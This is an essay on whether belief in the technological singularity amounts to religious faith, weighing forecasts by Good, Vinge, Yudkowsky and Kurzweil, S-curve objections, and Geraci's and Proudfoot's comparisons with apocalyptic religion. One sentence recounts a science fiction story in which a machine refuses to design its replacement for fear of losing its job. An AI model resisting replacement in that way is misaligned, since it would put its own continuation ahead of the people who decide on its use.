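# Is Belief in the Technological Singularity a Form of Faith?

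## What a singularity is and what it means to believe on faith

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines quickly become far more intelligent than people, because each generation of machines designs a better one. The statistician I. J. Good described the process in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Some philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters have since argued that the event is likely, and several have predicted when it will happen. Others think it is improbable or that the idea is muddled. Critics have complained for years that believers hold their view the way other people hold a religion. In 2012 the AI researchers Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello turned this complaint into a philosophical argument. Their paper, "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic", argues that believers lack the evidence such a belief requires.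 Judging this argument requires knowing what the singularity would be and what it means to believe on faith, and people use both terms loosely.

### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

A superintelligence is a machine, or a system of machines, that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual activity. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify because it beats people only at arithmetic. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggests a gap at least as wide as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. He calls such a system AI++. He uses AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. For his argument, he measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so a machine could qualify whether or not it is conscious.

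An intelligence explosion is one route to superintelligence. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could then design a better one still. In his reply to commentators on his article, Chalmers uses "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" interchangeably for a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. The dispute over faith is about the singularity in this sense.

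A person can reject the singularity and still expect machines cleverer than any human, because the idea concerns how machines reach superintelligence as well as whether they do. Human engineers might build such machines through a century of patient work, without an intelligence explosion. The computer scientist Toby Walsh held a position close to this in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but argued that their intelligence would probably not run away.

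More recent writers also ask what the machines would have to improve. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology, or chip production. The software loop could drive an explosion alone if it is strong enough. Otherwise, an explosion might still follow once AI can also design better chips, or once it can speed up their manufacture as well. Automation would probably reach the software loop first, and that loop has the shortest delays. Chip production has the longest because it requires building new factories.

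### Accelerating change, and singularities in mathematics

People use "the singularity" to mean several different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the intelligence explosion, complained in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that writers were mixing these ideas together. One is accelerating change, which he credits to the inventor Ray Kurzweil among others. It holds that technological progress speeds up because new technology helps create more technology. Its bolder advocates add that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive. The novelist Vernor Vinge argued that nobody can predict a future shaped by minds smarter than ours, just as nobody can know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move without playing as well as Deep Blue. Yudkowsky called this idea the event horizon.

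These ideas are compatible in their mild versions but contradict each other in their strong ones. A forecaster who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, rejects Vinge's claim that the period after that arrival is unpredictable. The forecast also conflicts with Good's claim, because after an intelligence explosion progress would no longer keep to the pace that human designers set. The distinction matters when weighing evidence, because decades of faster chips are good evidence that computing has accelerated, but they are relevant to an intelligence explosion only when combined with an argument that machines can take over the work of improving machines.

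The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops having a finite value. Walsh gives the function 1/(1 − t) as an example. At t = 0.9 it equals 10, at t = 0.99 it equals 100, at t = 0.999 it equals 1,000, and at t = 1 it has no value. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity in a finite time. Exponential growth does not, since a function such as 2^t doubles with every unit of t but is finite at every t.

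A version of the technological story does run to infinity on paper. Suppose that researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

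If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. He accepts that physics rules out infinitely many doublings. He claims that both speed and intelligence might go far beyond the human range before reaching a physical limit, and he uses the mathematical singularity only as a metaphor for this.

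In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) breaks the hypothesis into a quantity (the general intelligence of machines), a claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that the growth will end in a fundamental break in human history. Exponential growth may be too slow to produce such a break. He calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty. Walsh points out that an exponential curve on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so "intelligence will grow exponentially" has no definite meaning until somebody says how to measure intelligence.

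The best-known hyperbolic forecast was about world population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Their formula roughly divides 179 billion by the number of years remaining until then. It gives a little under 3 billion people with 66 years to go, which is about right for 1960, and some 18 billion with ten years to go. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reported that the population on that day was just over 8 billion and that many countries were worrying about low birth rates. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. But the curve was meant seriously, and it did fairly well until about 1993. It failed because people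 chose to have fewer children, which the equation did not allow for. Thorstad takes the episode as a warning that fast growth often slows down. It also shows that a badly wrong forecast can still have been based on data.

### Fideism

Fideism is the view that faith does not need the support of reason or evidence, and may even oppose them. The name comes from *fides*, Latin for faith. Richard Amesbury distinguishes fideism from religious belief in general in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism*. A Christian who believes in God because the order of nature seems to require a designer is relying on an argument, which a fideist would consider unnecessary. French theologians were using the word by 1854, and a few decades later Catholic writers used it to criticize colleagues who trusted tradition over argument. Popes have since condemned fideism by name. Two French Protestants, Eugène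 Ménégoz and Auguste Sabatier, adopted the label for themselves, but few others have since.

The usual example of a fideist is the church father Tertullian (c. 160–230), who asked what Athens had to do with Jerusalem, meaning what philosophy had to do with faith. He wrote something closer to "it is believable because it is foolish" than to "I believe because it is absurd", the line popular accounts wrongly attribute to him. He seems to have meant the specific paradox of a God who becomes human while remaining wholly other. The scholar Eric Osborn concluded that Tertullian was a "most improbable fideist".

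Søren Kierkegaard (1813–1855), the Danish philosopher, looks like a better candidate. He held that faith requires a leap, and that a belief which waited on the results of historical or scientific research would not be faith. He compared the believer to someone floating over 70,000 fathoms of water, who has to keep hold of the uncertainty. J. L. Mackie, a twentieth-century critic, called this intellectual Russian roulette. But Kierkegaard wrote most of his books under pseudonyms, and the opinions in them may not be his. He also insisted that believers cannot believe plain nonsense, because they would understand that it was nonsense. Amesbury reads him as holding that faith and reason are compatible, and that reason is useful for finding its own limits.

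Philosophers disagree about how much fideism claims. Butcher (2013), in *Fideism, Evidentialism, and the Epistemology of Religious Belief*, compares definitions that vary widely in strength. Terence Penelhum says fideists make faith the judge of reason. Richard Popkin says they base religious belief on faith rather than on evidence or reasoning. John Bishop defends a much weaker version, in which people may sometimes be justified in holding and acting on religious beliefs that lack sufficient evidence. His version allows belief to go beyond the evidence where the evidence is ambiguous, but not against it.

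On all these definitions, a fideist thinks the belief in question does not need evidence. Someone who believes on thin evidence while thinking it ample is mistaken about the evidence, but is not a fideist. The 2012 paper uses its own definition of fideism, but the distinction still matters because, as Amesbury observes, the word is now used mainly as a term of abuse.

### Evidence for a claim and reasons to act on it

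The opposing view is evidentialism, which holds that one should believe a claim only as far as one's evidence supports it. The Victorian writer W. K. Clifford gave its classic statement when he wrote that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for every one, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

Blaise Pascal had already tried to get around such a rule in the seventeenth century. He thought that reason cannot settle whether God exists, and that declining to choose amounts to choosing against. He therefore compared the stakes. If God exists, the believer gains an infinite reward; if not, the believer loses a finite amount, *c*. If *p* is the probability that God exists, the expected value of believing is *p* × ∞ − (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is infinite for any *p* above zero. Critics reply that many possible gods could offer an infinite reward, and the calculation gives no reason to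 prefer one. They also doubt that people can believe at will. Pascal's answer was that they should go to Mass, take the holy water and let belief grow.

Even if these objections fail, the wager gives only a practical reason to believe in God and doesn't make God's existence any more probable. A homeowner has a similar reason to buy fire insurance without believing that the house will burn down. Chalmers also gives a practical reason when he writes that even a small chance of a singularity would make it worth thinking about in advance. People can follow that advice without expecting a singularity. Pascal, however, wanted the gambler to end up believing in God.

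The American philosopher William James answered Clifford in "The Will to Believe". He argued that people want both to find truth and to avoid error, and that a person who always waits for proof puts avoiding error first without any proof that this is the right order. Someone who won't trust a new acquaintance before seeing evidence of goodwill, for example, may never make a friend. James therefore allowed belief without proof when the choice is live (the person could really accept either option), forced (there is no third option), momentous, and impossible to decide on intellectual grounds. This does not permit belief against the evidence. One objection to James's argument is that belief comes in degrees. A person who can think a claim 30 percent likely need not accept or reject it, so the choice no longer looks forced.

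### Three meanings of "it is a faith"

Most people who call belief in the singularity a faith draw none of these distinctions. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* introduced Yudkowsky and the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, as clever people whose beliefs he found preposterous. He clearly disapproves, but it is harder to tell what he thinks has gone wrong.

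He might mean that the idea resembles a religious doctrine or descends from one. Yudkowsky had already mocked this reaction in his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describing a man who has half-read a blog post about a newspaper article and dismisses it all as "geek religion". One would test this claim by comparing the doctrines and tracing who borrowed what from whom.

The charge might instead be Clifford's, that people are more confident in the singularity than the evidence justifies. Judging that charge requires examining each argument and the relevant observations, because where the belief came from does not settle whether the evidence is strong enough.

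The remaining possibility is that believers might refuse to give the idea up whatever happened. According to Gizmodo, Good, the statistician who proposed the intelligence explosion, disbelieved in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability so that he could still learn from new data. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies the odds on a claim by how many times likelier the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Odds of zero therefore stay at zero whatever the evidence. A person who is wholly certain that a claim is true gives zero odds to its being false, so no evidence can change their mind, whereas someone who is 99 percent sure can still be persuaded otherwise.

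Each of these charges can hold while the other two fail. Suppose three neighbours expect rain on Saturday. The first relies on an old rhyme about a saint's day, but she has checked it against thirty years of her own rainfall records, found that it does well, and would drop it if the records stopped supporting it. Only the religious origin of her belief counts against it. The second saw a single dark cloud on Thursday. His evidence is poor, but his belief has no religious origin and he will change his mind as soon as he hears a proper forecast. The third read the weather service's forecast of a 90 percent chance of rain, so on Thursday he has the best evidence of the three. The service withdraws the forecast on Friday and the sky is clear on Saturday, but he still tells people to take an umbrella. Nobody could have known before Friday that he would hold on to his belief after the evidence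 changed.

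## Dated predictions and their grounds, 1965 to 2005

In their chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, Bringsjord and his co-authors list four predicted dates for the singularity: 2000 (Good), 2005 to 2030 (Vinge), 2021 (Yudkowsky) and 2030 (Kurzweil). The four were predicting different events, although the list makes their guesses look alike, and some gave much better grounds than others.

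### Good and the word "unquestionably"

Good gave his first date three years before the paper that made the idea famous. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, they could probably match a baby, and with slightly more, a baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed, "for what it is worth", that this would happen in 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case computers would search records and translate languages at great speed but never be inspired. He thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling. In a note he suggested that one could arise because a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just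 as a business can grow too large.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than any individual at all intellectual work, including designing machines, and concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Good's definition guarantees that the machine designs better than any person. An explosion also requires that each new machine can improve on itself and that the improvements do not dwindle. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, its successor scores 110, and each later gain is half the one before. The scores go 115, 117.5, 118.75 and so on, never reaching 120, so there is no explosion even though every machine designs a better one. The definition also compares the machine with individuals, while large organisations design computers. A machine could outperform every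 engineer and still work more slowly than several thousand of them together.

Good did not discuss these possibilities in 1965, but he did answer a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement for fear of losing its job. He replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

He was more careful about whether anyone would build the first machine. He put the human cortex at about five billion neurons and expected electronic parts to run about a million times faster than the brain. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, he reckoned, simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars. If a machine of ordinary human intelligence was possible, he thought it "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would make it ultraintelligent. In a list of conclusions that he describes as mainly his own opinions, he called it "more probable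 than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His evidence for that prediction was modest, but so was the claim. The word "unquestionably" is harder to defend, since he gave no evidence about how fast the improvements would come.

### Vinge and the hardware trend

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA symposium, relied much more on data. Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biology. All but the last depended on computer hardware, and he based his forecast "largely" on its improvement, which had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results in thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human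 intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He had only analogies for what would follow, mainly that people solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads.

Predicting a date from a hardware trend requires knowing how much hardware is enough. Vinge reported that researchers at a workshop in August 1992 disagreed about this. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's window. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, in which case computers could be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, closing a gap of a thousand takes 20 years and a gap of ten billion takes 66, so the same trend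 supports dates almost half a century apart.

Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. Engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. The world would have some very powerful computers, but none of them would ever "wake up". Someone determined to keep the idea whatever happened would be unlikely to have offered such a test. In a talk for the USENIX conference, Vinge (2005) treated the singularity as one of several scenarios, the one in which exponential hardware growth lasts long enough.

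### Yudkowsky and 2021

Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* was closer to a manifesto than a forecast. Yudkowsky (1996) described it, in a message of 18 November announcing it, as an attempt to convey how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. The essay also offered an interim meaning of life, to reach the singularity "as fast as possible". Yudkowsky's 2001 version opens with the question of what happens to a two-year doubling of computing speed once AIs running on those computers do the research. This is the reasoning behind the speed explosion, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last.

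Bringsjord and his co-authors attribute the year 2021 to the essay but do not give the grounds for that date. The halving series gives only the length of the explosion after AIs take over the research, so to arrive at a year, a forecaster must also estimate when that takeover will happen.

Yudkowsky later stopped relying on the trend but kept the mechanism. He wrote on his website that the kind of singularity he worked on "has little to do with Moore's Law". In December 2021 he published an essay arguing against predicting when AI will arrive by estimating when computers will match the brain. According to the *Moore's Law* entry of a wiki on the blog Astral Codex Ten, his first example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who used this method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010.

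### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil made the most detailed case, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the long essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and a 2005 book. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* applies its law to evolutionary processes, which for Kurzweil include both life and technology. Each stage of such a process yields better methods, which help produce the next stage, so progress compounds. Success also attracts money, which makes the rate of growth rise too. Any one method, or "paradigm", eventually reaches its limits, but a new one then replaces it and growth continues.

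Kurzweil's best evidence is the price of calculation. For 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, he plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his points curved upwards. Performance per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The machines belonged to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

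Moore's law covers only the last of Kurzweil's five paradigms, because Gordon Moore, later chairman of Intel, was counting transistors on integrated circuits, which did not exist until about 1958. Moore projected in 1965 that the count would double every year, then in 1975 changed this to every two years, as the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis notes in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, but he could continue his own curve past that date because he measured calculations per dollar, whatever device did the calculating. For the curve to continue, a sixth paradigm had to arrive in time, and he expected it to be three-dimensional circuits. His evidence was that a new paradigm had taken over four times before.

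Kurzweil also offered a weaker line of evidence. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) plots what fifteen thinkers and reference works considered the key events between the Big Bang and the Internet. The gaps between events shrink towards the present, but they might do so on any such list, because people know far more about recent centuries than about the distant past. In a postscript in the Kurzweil Library, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected more broadly that Kurzweil blended very different phenomena into single curves, and asked whether he was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil replied that adding more machines made the trend clearer, and asked whether Lanier really imagined a calculator from 1901 with better price-performance than a computer from 2001. That is a good answer about computers, but it doesn't address the lists of key events. When the writer Kevin Drum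 extended the line through those events, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*.

The 2001 essay also contains a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power:

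V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is exponential growth. He then lets spending on computers, N, grow exponentially too, so that dW/dt = c₂NV. Now the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and the result is a double exponential. (The solution he printed has time squared in the exponent, which is slower, but the formula he fitted to his data is a true double exponential.)

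To turn the curve into dates, he estimated the brain's capacity as 100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second, or 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. His curve reaches that level for $1,000 around 2023, and the capacity of ten billion brains for the same price around 2049. He argued that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter, and for a curve this steep he was right. If the true figure is a thousand times higher, computers need ten more doublings, or ten more years at one doubling a year.

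These dates are for hardware. Kurzweil wrote that enough hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence, since a machine also needs the right software. He thought the most promising way to get that software was to copy the brain. Researchers could scan a frozen brain slice by slice or, by about 2030, send robots the size of blood cells through a living one. He pointed out that scanners were getting sharper, and that the Human Genome Project had finished early after critics calculated that it would take thousands of years. But the genome project was complete once scientists had read the sequence, whereas after scanning a whole brain they would still have to work out which details matter and get a copy to run. His price curve can't be used to estimate how long that would take.

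Kurzweil argued that once a computer reached the human level, it would "necessarily soar past it". He reasoned that computers can pass a learned skill to one another in seconds, are faster than neurons, and have better memories than people.

The fideism paper's date of 2030 is misleading. The paper cites Kurzweil's 1999 book, but according to AI Impacts' summary of his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that intelligence would not have expanded enough by the early 2030s for a singularity. He put it in the mid-2040s, when the computing capacity produced each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He later told Futurism that he expected a machine to pass a valid Turing test, and so reach human-level intelligence, in 2029, and the singularity to come in 2045. The fideism paper's date is therefore close to his forecast for human-level AI.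 His singularity also differs from Good's explosion, because he expected people to merge with the machines and become more intelligent themselves.

### Modis's objection and Kurzweil's reply

Modis's main objection in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011) is that every exponential curve that represents a real growth process is part of some logistic curve. A logistic curve, or S-curve, describes growth that depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room is left. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly while there is plenty of grass, then more slowly, and their number settles at the most the field can feed.

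Modis's best example is American oil. He found that an exponential fitted the country's cumulative oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic did, but fitted worse and worse after that. An exponential forecast made in 1951 would have been wrong despite being based on more than ninety years of data.

Modis also tried to estimate how much growth remained. He argued that a process begins to affect society seriously at between 7 and 13 percent of its ceiling, so from that point it can grow only seven to fourteen times larger. This argument was weaker because he assumed a low ceiling from the start. For transistors on a chip, he got 12.5 percent by allowing three more doublings, which multiply a number by eight.

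Replying alongside Modis's chapter in Eden and colleagues' volume, Kurzweil protested that his own book made the same point about S-curves. Each paradigm levels off, he wrote, but the price of calculation keeps falling because another paradigm takes over. Modis's examples of slowing growth included car accidents, AIDS cases and the American economy, and Kurzweil answered that none of these was an information technology. Modis had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that a series of small S-curves sits inside a larger one, which also levels off. Kurzweil called the point irrelevant, but he accepted that physics sets an ultimate limit, which he placed trillions of times above current performance.

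Modis had also accused believers of measuring intelligence by speed of calculation. Kurzweil answered with an example of better software. A planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of roughly 43,000. This shows that software can improve faster than hardware on a well-defined mathematical problem, but it doesn't show whether general intelligence improves in the same way.

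### Why the early part of a curve cannot settle it

Some algebra shows why neither man could win this argument by pointing at a graph. A logistic curve with ceiling M has the formula

X = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))),

where t₀ is the time at which it reaches half its ceiling and a sets how steeply it rises. Far back in time it is almost identical to the exponential E = M·e^(a(t − t₀)). Write u for e^(a(t − t₀)). Then E = Mu and X = Mu/(1 + u), so X/E = 1/(1 + u). The share of the ceiling that the logistic has reached is s = X/M = u/(1 + u), which means that X/E = 1 − s. The logistic therefore lies below the exponential by exactly the share of the ceiling it has reached.

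If the logistic has a ceiling of 1,000, the exponential is at 111 when the logistic reaches 100, so the logistic is 10 percent lower. (Modis lists the gap as 11.1 percent in his table because he divides it by the lower number.) The table below compares the two curves each time the exponential doubles.

| Exponential | Logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 | Gap, equal to the share of the ceiling reached |
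|---|---|---|
| 31 | 30 | 3% |
| 63 | 59 | 6% |
| 125 | 111 | 11% |
| 250 | 200 | 20% |
| 500 | 333 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 667 | 67% |
| 4,000 | 800 | 80% |

A gap of 10 percent is invisible in data like Kurzweil's, because his fitted formula rises by more than fourteen powers of ten between 1900 and 2000. On a graph one metre high, the two curves would be about three millimetres apart when the logistic was at a tenth of its ceiling, and two centimetres apart at half. Computers on sale in the same year differ by more than that. The early data fit a ceiling ten or a million times higher just as well.

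Kurzweil found that the percentage growth rate in his data had risen over the century. On a single logistic curve, or S-curve, that rate only falls, so he had reason to talk of a series of S-curves. The acceleration doesn't seem to have lasted, at least for the chips that now run most AI. *Trends in GPU price performance*, an analysis of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, puts the doubling time for performance per dollar at about two and a half years, compared with the one year that Kurzweil reported in 2001.

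The lists of key events are even less decisive. Kurzweil saw exponential growth in his fifteen lists. In 2002, Modis fitted a logistic curve to thirteen sources of the same kind and, according to Singularity Weblog, concluded that the curve had peaked around 1990. But he also derived a prediction that could distinguish the two curves. He calculated that if growth was exponential, 2025 alone would contain more milestones than the entire twentieth century.

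### A trend, a mechanism and no tested link

Vinge also replied briefly to Modis in the same volume. He thought the critical question was how much computing and software it takes to produce superhuman intelligence, and whether progress would get that far. Progress could continue for decades without reaching the required level, or follow an S-curve and pass that level before flattening. In 1993, neither Vinge nor anyone else could have known what the level was.

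By 2005 these authors had a well-documented trend, the falling price of calculation, and a plausible mechanism, in which machines that are good at design build better machines. But human engineers had produced nearly all of the trend, so it did not show the mechanism at work. Kurzweil came closest to connecting the two. In his equations, knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, which is a simple version of machines helping to improve machines. But he measured only computing power, not knowledge, and an industry that spent more each year on engineers could have produced a similar curve. His direct evidence was that engineers had drawn the first computers on paper, while by 2005 computers worked out many details of their successors. This shows that computers helped with design, but to predict an explosion, one would also need to know how much faster design improves when the designer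 becomes more intelligent, and whether that gain shrinks from one generation to the next.

Yudkowsky eventually made this the central problem. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he called it the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He observed that several people had written equations for sudden speed-ups in economic growth, but very few had tried to treat Good's thesis formally.

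## The comparison with religion, from 2006 to the present

While Kurzweil and his critics argued over growth curves, scholars of religion noticed that his books promised eternal life and perhaps the return of the dead, as well as faster computers. Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies at Manhattan College, wrote about such promises in essays in 2006 and 2008 and in a 2010 book. He argued that popular books about robots had borrowed their structure from Jewish and Christian predictions of the end of the world, and he called the result "Apocalyptic AI".

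### Geraci's Apocalyptic AI

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) compares ancient religious texts with modern books about AI. The ancient texts include Paul's letters, the Book of Revelation, and three Jewish works that most Bibles leave out, 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra and 1 Enoch. Their writers expected that God would very soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer and establish a new kingdom free of it. The modern texts are mainly two books by Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and two by Kurzweil. In these books, evolution takes God's role, and the enemy is the human body, which learns slowly and dies. Moravec and Kurzweil predict that machines will overtake people and that people will copy their minds into machines, which they call uploading.

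Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, reduce Apocalyptic AI to four features. The table lists them beside the ancient beliefs.

| Feature | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good against evil | Mind against body, machine against biology |
| Alienation | Good people suffer | Biological minds learn slowly and die |
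| A glorious new world | God's kingdom | A universe full of computation, Moravec's "Mind Fire" |
| Transformed people | Angelic bodies that never die | Minds uploaded into machines |

Even the order of events is similar. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the Earth is destroyed and the New Jerusalem comes. Moravec expected robots to first give people a comfortable, Eden-like life on Earth, and uploading to come later. Geraci admits that some authors in his group fit the comparison less well. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, thinks people will add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

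Resemblance alone can't show borrowing, since two groups of people who fear death might invent similar stories independently. Geraci therefore also looks at Japan. In Shinto tradition, sacred power can reside in manufactured things as well as in trees and rocks. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Japanese robotics thus developed in a different religious setting, which is some evidence that local religion shapes what people expect of robots, although Japan and the United States also differ in many other ways.

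Geraci thinks the religious ideas deserve public debate because they influence how governments and investors spend money, "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions". He does not say that the forecasts are false. Most of his parallels concern uploading, which an intelligence explosion doesn't require. Good's 1965 argument for the explosion doesn't depend on wanting to escape a mortal body. Nor does it use his paper's opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon and sounds like a hope of rescue.

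### Proudfoot on surviving as software

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot took the comparison further in "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?", her chapter of the 2012 volume that Eden and colleagues edited. The fideism paper, which follows it in the volume, leaves open whether the singularity is religious in nature. Proudfoot starts from the biologist Julian Huxley, who in the 1950s called for a new religion that would drop gods and spirits and use the findings of science. She thinks Kurzweil has supplied one. She calls this fusion of science and religion "techno-supernaturalism" and also finds it in Moravec, the physicist Frank Tipler and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

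Proudfoot draws some striking parallels with religious writing. The medieval rabbi Maimonides called the body only the carrier of the soul, and Tipler calls the soul a program that runs on the brain. Kurzweil compares the singularity to the sun, which is easier to look at by squinting than directly, and St Anselm wrote in a similar way about the light in which God lives. Maimonides said that nobody on earth can comprehend the bliss of the world to come, and Bostrom says much the same about the happiness of "posthumans", the enhanced beings that people might become. Proudfoot objects that the rest of us learn very little from a promise that only posthumans can understand.

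Her main argument is about whether a person could survive uploading at all. Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern of information, a view he calls patternism. On this view, a computer file is the same person as someone who has died if it has the same pattern as that person's brain. Suppose that a woman, A, dies and engineers start two perfect copies of her. One copy, B, lives on the Internet, and the other, C, lives in a robot near a distant star. Patternism then implies that

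A = B and A = C, so B = C.

B and C are having different experiences light years apart, yet they are supposed to be one person. Denying that C is A doesn't help, because B has no better claim to be A. Philosophers call this the duplication problem.

The engineers could promise to run only one copy, but Proudfoot calls this a practical answer to a logical problem. Believers in uploading want spare copies anyway, in case of accidents. Moravec accepted that both copies, B and C, would be A at first and said they would become different people as their memories diverged. This leads to the same difficulty, because if B and C start as the same person and each is still that person a year later, then the two later copies are also one person, which Moravec denies.

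Proudfoot suggests that patternists could avoid the problem by using fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be partly true. "A = B" and "A = C" could each be half true while "B = C" is false. But the idea of a half-true identity needs explaining, and the philosopher Gareth Evans argued in 1978 that there can be no such thing. He reasoned that if it is indeterminate whether A is B, then B has the property of being indeterminately identical to A. A doesn't have that property, because A is definitely A. Two things with different properties can't be the same thing, so A is not B.

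Another possibility is to drop the claim of identity and say only that A survives *as* B and *as* C. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this about as good as ordinary survival. Proudfoot replies that whatever survives in that case is not A. She compares the difficulty to the problem of evil in traditional religion, which believers may be able to solve, but only with a very good answer.

### Two passages in Kurzweil

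Proudfoot then argues that Kurzweil twice keeps a belief after admitting something that should make him drop it. In the first case, Kurzweil imagines engineers copying his mind while he is still alive. He writes that the copy may look and act like him but isn't him, and that destroying the original would not change that. This is a counterexample to patternism, because the copy has his pattern. Kurzweil still writes that "despite these dilemmas my personal philosophy remains based on patternism". Proudfoot quotes Voltaire, who said that faith means believing what our understanding takes to be false.

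The other passage is about checking whether an upload has worked. Kurzweil proposes a personal version of the Turing test, in which a human judge tries to tell the copy from the original person. He also says that no objective test can guarantee that anything is conscious, although a successful upload would have to be conscious. He would accept that an entity was conscious if it seemed so, and he calls this "a philosophical and not a scientific position". Proudfoot compares this with Martin Luther's advice that a believer should not care whether a doctrine agrees with reason.

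The first passage is better evidence for her charge, although people often keep a theory while they look for a way around a problem. Astronomers used Newton's theory of gravity for decades after finding that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit it. The second passage is close to how everyone treats a neighbour's consciousness, which people have no objective test for and accept largely because the neighbour seems conscious. The neighbour also has a brain like theirs, which an upload would not have, so Kurzweil is stretching a normal practice further than most people would. But neither passage is about whether machines will become more intelligent than people.

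### Heylighen's reply, and the fear of death

The cybernetician Francis Heylighen replied to Proudfoot in the same volume. He agreed about the parallels and thought it obvious that the technological vision came from the religious one. Tipler had first presented his ideas as pure science and later made clear that he was a devout Catholic. Heylighen wrote that even a staunch atheist can't avoid the influence of an idea as common as the afterlife, and may try to weaken its religious pull by giving it a scientific form.

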